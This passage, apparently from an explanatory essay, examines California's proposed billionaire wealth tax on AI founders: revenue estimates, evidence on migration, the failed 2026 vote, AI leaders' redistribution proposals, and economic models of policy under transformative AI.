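The drafters replied that extra-vote shares count as publicly traded and that owners could submit their own appraisal. In an open letter, they promised that nobody would pay tax on more than the market value of their holdings, according to OccupySF's *The architects of California’s wealth tax idea want to clarify some things*. Walczak was not reassured, because an owner whose appraisal the state rejected could face a penalty of up to 40% of the underpaid tax. The Tax Foundation, where Walczak works, warned that founders might have to give up control, with serious consequences for employers and investors. A critic of concentrated control might welcome that outcome,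 but the drafters said they had never intended it. Under the ordinary rules, a founder who sold 9% of their shares could have kept their say over Anthropic.

### How much the tax would have raised

Nobody knows how much California would have collected. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), the official, nonpartisan estimate, gives no figure more precise than tens of billions of dollars. The economist Joshua Rauh and his colleagues summarised a much more pessimistic study in *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*. Walczak also estimated the lost income tax, in a paper reported in CalTax's *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion*. CalTax, a taxpayers' association, campaigned against the measure.

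| Estimate | Revenue from the tax | Income tax lost each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boll and colleagues, main estimate | $104 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Boll and colleagues, if four billionaires left in time | $89 billion | $0.51 billion |
| Legislative Analyst's Office | tens of billions | less than $1 billion |
| Rauh's team | about $30 billion | enough to outweigh the revenue over time |
| Walczak, reported by CalTax | no estimate | $3.5–4.5 billion |

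Researchers disagree about who left California before the cut-off. Fortune (2026) counted only six prominent billionaires who had announced their departure by then, but Rauh's team calculated that those six took almost 30% of the taxable wealth with them. Boll and colleagues doubt that most of them had really moved. Brin, for instance, was reportedly still working at Google's offices in California, and the state is strict about what counts as leaving.

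The estimates of lost income tax differ because Walczak assumed that billionaires have taxable income equal to 2.25% of their wealth, while Boll and colleagues found from company filings that Page, Brin and Mark Zuckerberg received income equal to only 0.38% of the value of their listed shares in 2025. Their departure would therefore cost the state much less than their wealth suggests.

The biggest disagreement is about how long the loss would last. Rauh's team assumed that the state would permanently lose the taxes of billionaires who left. At their discount rate of 1.5%, losing $1 billion every year forever is equivalent to losing $67 billion today, which could offset most of the revenue. Boll and colleagues answer that nobody has a reason to stay away permanently because of a tax they have already paid. That is true only if people believe the tax will never return. Billionaires had some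 reason to doubt this, since a state that had raised $100 billion this way would be tempted to do it again.

### What earlier wealth taxes show

Twelve rich countries taxed net wealth in 1990 and only four did in 2017, according to the OECD. Boll and colleagues point out that most of the European taxes exempted businesses whose owners still helped to manage them. Under those exemptions, an AI founder who ran the company would have paid nothing on a $20 billion stake. Critics often take the decline in wealth taxes as proof that they fail, but it mainly shows that a tax with large exemptions raises little. It is weaker evidence about a tax without them.

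Wealth taxes lead some wealthy people to move, but estimates of the effect vary. When every Spanish region except Madrid taxed wealth, the number of wealthy taxpayers in Madrid rose by 7.5% relative to other regions. In Switzerland, a wealth tax one percentage point higher reduced declared wealth by 43%, but only about a quarter of that reduction came from people moving. The Spanish and Swiss results both suggest that each percentage point of annual wealth tax drives away about 10% of taxable wealth. Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues found a much smaller effect in Denmark and Sweden, about 2%, perhaps because leaving a country is harder than leaving a region.

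Boll and colleagues use the 10% figure to work out the yearly tax rate that would raise the most money. Suppose the rate is t, the taxable wealth is Z, and each percentage point of tax drives away e% of that wealth. Raising the rate slightly gains revenue in proportion to Z but loses revenue in proportion to t × e × Z, so revenue grows until t = 1/e, which is 10% a year when e is 10. A 1% tax would raise 88% of what it would if nobody moved. Over decades, a yearly tax also shrinks the fortunes themselves, which lowers the revenue-maximising rate to 3.8%.

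This calculation leaves out the other three quarters of the Swiss response, such as people declaring less than they own. With e at 43, revenue would peak at 2.3% a year even before the fortunes shrank. Boll and colleagues think California's rules left few ways to hide or undervalue assets, and listed shares make up 65% of the billionaires' wealth there. For AI founders whose companies have listed, e is probably closer to 10 than to 43, but it is much harder to estimate for owners of private companies.

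Few people could escape a federal wealth tax by moving, because American citizens owe federal tax wherever they live. Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2019 proposal would have charged 2% a year on wealth between $50 million and $1 billion and 3% on wealth above that, so a founder with $20 billion would have owed $589 million a year. A more recent version, according to her office, includes a 40% tax on the wealth above $50 million of anyone who gives up citizenship, and audits of at least 30% of the people who owe the wealth tax. The Supreme Court might strike such a tax down, because the Constitution requires "direct" taxes to be divided among the states by population.

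The evidence on innovation is weaker. California start-ups received an average of 47.7% of the equity invested in American start-ups between 2006 and 2024. Their share rose to 60.3% in 2025 and 81.6% in the first half of 2026, when investors already knew about Proposition 40. Boll and colleagues conclude that the proposal had not discouraged the surge. But a few very large investments in companies like Anthropic and OpenAI caused most of it, and they could easily hide a decline elsewhere. Investors may also have expected the measure to fail. The figures also cannot show whether the measure would deter people from starting companies in later years, such as 2030.

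### The campaign and the vote

Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax from the start, as did allies of the Democrats such as the California Teachers Association. In June 2026 the union sponsoring the tax offered to reduce the rate to 2%, but the talks failed. Billionaires spent $378 million against the measure, more than ten times what its supporters spent (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). The donors included Brin and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Opponents spent about a third of a cent for each dollar of the $104 billion that Boll and colleagues expected the tax to raise.

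Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count of 9 November. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, a rival measure that bans new taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. Its campaign advertised it as protection for pensions, although billionaires had provided $159 million of its funding (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). The union plans to try again in 2028, but voters would have to undo the ban because state legislators cannot repeal it.

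The billionaires' money surely helped their side in such a close vote, but many voters may have believed Newsom's warning that the tax was a bad deal for the state. On the same day, Californians extended higher income tax rates on people earning more than $371,000, and Colorado adopted an 8.4% tax on income above $1 million. Voters seem more willing to tax high incomes than wealth, which suits founders who do not sell their shares. Whatever decided the vote, Proposition 42 fits Paul Krugman's worry that large fortunes make it harder to pass measures to limit them.

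### Plans from the industry and from politicians

Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* compares redistribution plans from several of the people who would pay for them. Dario Amodei's call for progressive taxation is the least convenient for its author, because he would owe a great deal. He also argues that other billionaires should support a good tax out of self-interest, because otherwise "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". His essay proposes no rate, so it is unclear how much he is offering to pay.

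OpenAI's policy blueprint of April 2026 proposes a public wealth fund, taxes on AI-driven returns and on automated labour, and a four-day week. A tax on returns would cost OpenAI little while it makes losses. A public fund might also give millions of voters a reason to want AI companies to succeed, including when a regulator is deciding whether to slow one down. OpenAI's foundation has committed $250 million to help workers and communities, about 0.125% of the value of its stake in the company.

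Sam Altman once favoured a universal basic income and now prefers "universal basic compute", in which everyone would receive some of AI's productive power. People could use their allowance to run their own AI workers, or sell it. This would help someone with a business idea more than someone who needs to pay rent next week. It would also suit OpenAI, which sells access to AI and could gain a very large customer if a government bought the allowance for the whole population.

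Musk wants the federal government to send everyone a "universal high income", and argues that robots will produce so much that the payments won't cause inflation. Axios describes no tax to fund it, and Musk would keep his shares and votes. The plan also assumes that the robots Tesla hopes to sell will exist. Jeff Bezos suggests that the poorer half of earners should pay no federal income tax. They pay only about 3% of the total, so this would cost the government little, and it would not reduce Bezos's fortune.

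In spring 2026 Warren called for new taxes on wealth and data centres to share the gains from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders campaigned for Proposition 40, and an October 2025 report by his Senate staff recommended a 32-hour week and a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers. Politicians have interests too, since Democrats who hope to run for president are courting Warren, and campaigns against billionaires win votes and small donations. These interests help to explain why industry leaders mostly propose to share AI's output while politicians propose to tax its owners, but they don't make any of the plans wrong.

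### What economic models find

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares many of these ideas in one model. In the model, production needs both hardware, such as machines, chips and robots, and instructions, which come from people or AI software. Neither is much use without the other. Once AI can do every essential task, companies can copy the software onto any available chip, so instructions become plentiful and hardware becomes scarce. Almost all income then goes to the owners of hardware, and the capital share approaches 100%.

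The table gives their results for that world, assuming that the government pays out the revenue from each tax or permit equally.

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares in capital for everyone | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, chips or robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build chips and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on consumption, energy or land | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
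| Token tax | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The token tax fails because software earns a shrinking share of income. At first the tax might reduce inequality more than a tax on capital would, since so few people own AI companies. But in the long run, the owners of chips and robots would hold the largest fortunes. Even without a tax, Anthropic's founders would fall behind these owners unless their company bought a great deal of hardware.

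Growiec and colleagues prefer equal ownership, which economists call universal basic capital, partly because owners who merely pay a tax will keep lobbying to reduce it. People would have to be barred from selling their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in 1992. Many sold them cheaply, and a few businessmen ended up controlling much of the economy.

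In this model, a universal income does little on its own, because giving everyone the same amount leaves the variance of incomes unchanged. It does reduce inequality measured as a ratio. If one person has $10,000 and another $90,000, giving each $50,000 leaves the gap at $80,000 but lowers the ratio from 9 to 2.3. The more important finding is that the payment must rise with income from capital, or it will soon be tiny compared with the owners' fortunes.

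The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Growiec and colleagues summarise, recommend a different order. They would have governments rely mainly on consumption taxes while wages are still falling, because a consumption tax at a constant rate does not discourage saving. Governments would tax capital directly once AI systems use a large part of output for purposes other than human consumption. Korinek has also suggested taxing land, which nobody can move abroad, although Trammell and Patel note that natural resources earn less than 5% of income.

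A consumption tax would fund public services but do little to limit private power. At a rate of 20%, a founder who spent $1.4 million a year would owe $280,000, no matter how many billions they held. Sales taxes also would not normally apply to super PAC donations.

The model has no numbers for real economies, and it assumes that inequality within each kind of asset stays constant unless policy changes it. If the rich save more and earn higher returns, as Trammell and Patel expect, a tax that looked sufficient at first would have to keep rising. The model also leaves out politics. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that this did not reduce overall employment. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to save money, even though residents could vote him out. Most residents also had wages, so they did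 not depend on the dividend alone.

### Gains in one country, losses in another

A call centre worker in Manila may lose a job to a model whose owners live in San Francisco. California or the United States can tax those owners, but the Philippines cannot, and a public wealth fund for Americans would pay the worker nothing. Growiec and colleagues find that when foreigners receive the income from AI, inequality inside the poorer country may fall, because fewer of the winners live there. The country still becomes poorer, so its inequality statistics would be misleading.

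Governments could tax AI companies where their customers are. American states already do something like this. If a company makes 20% of its American sales in California, it pays Californian corporate tax on 20% of its American profits, wherever its owners live. A country could use the same rule for AI, or require companies to contribute shares to a public fund in proportion to their sales there. Either policy would raise some revenue for a country like the Philippines, but both would raise the least in countries where people are too poor to buy much AI. Those countries would depend on richer governments or founders' charity for anything more.
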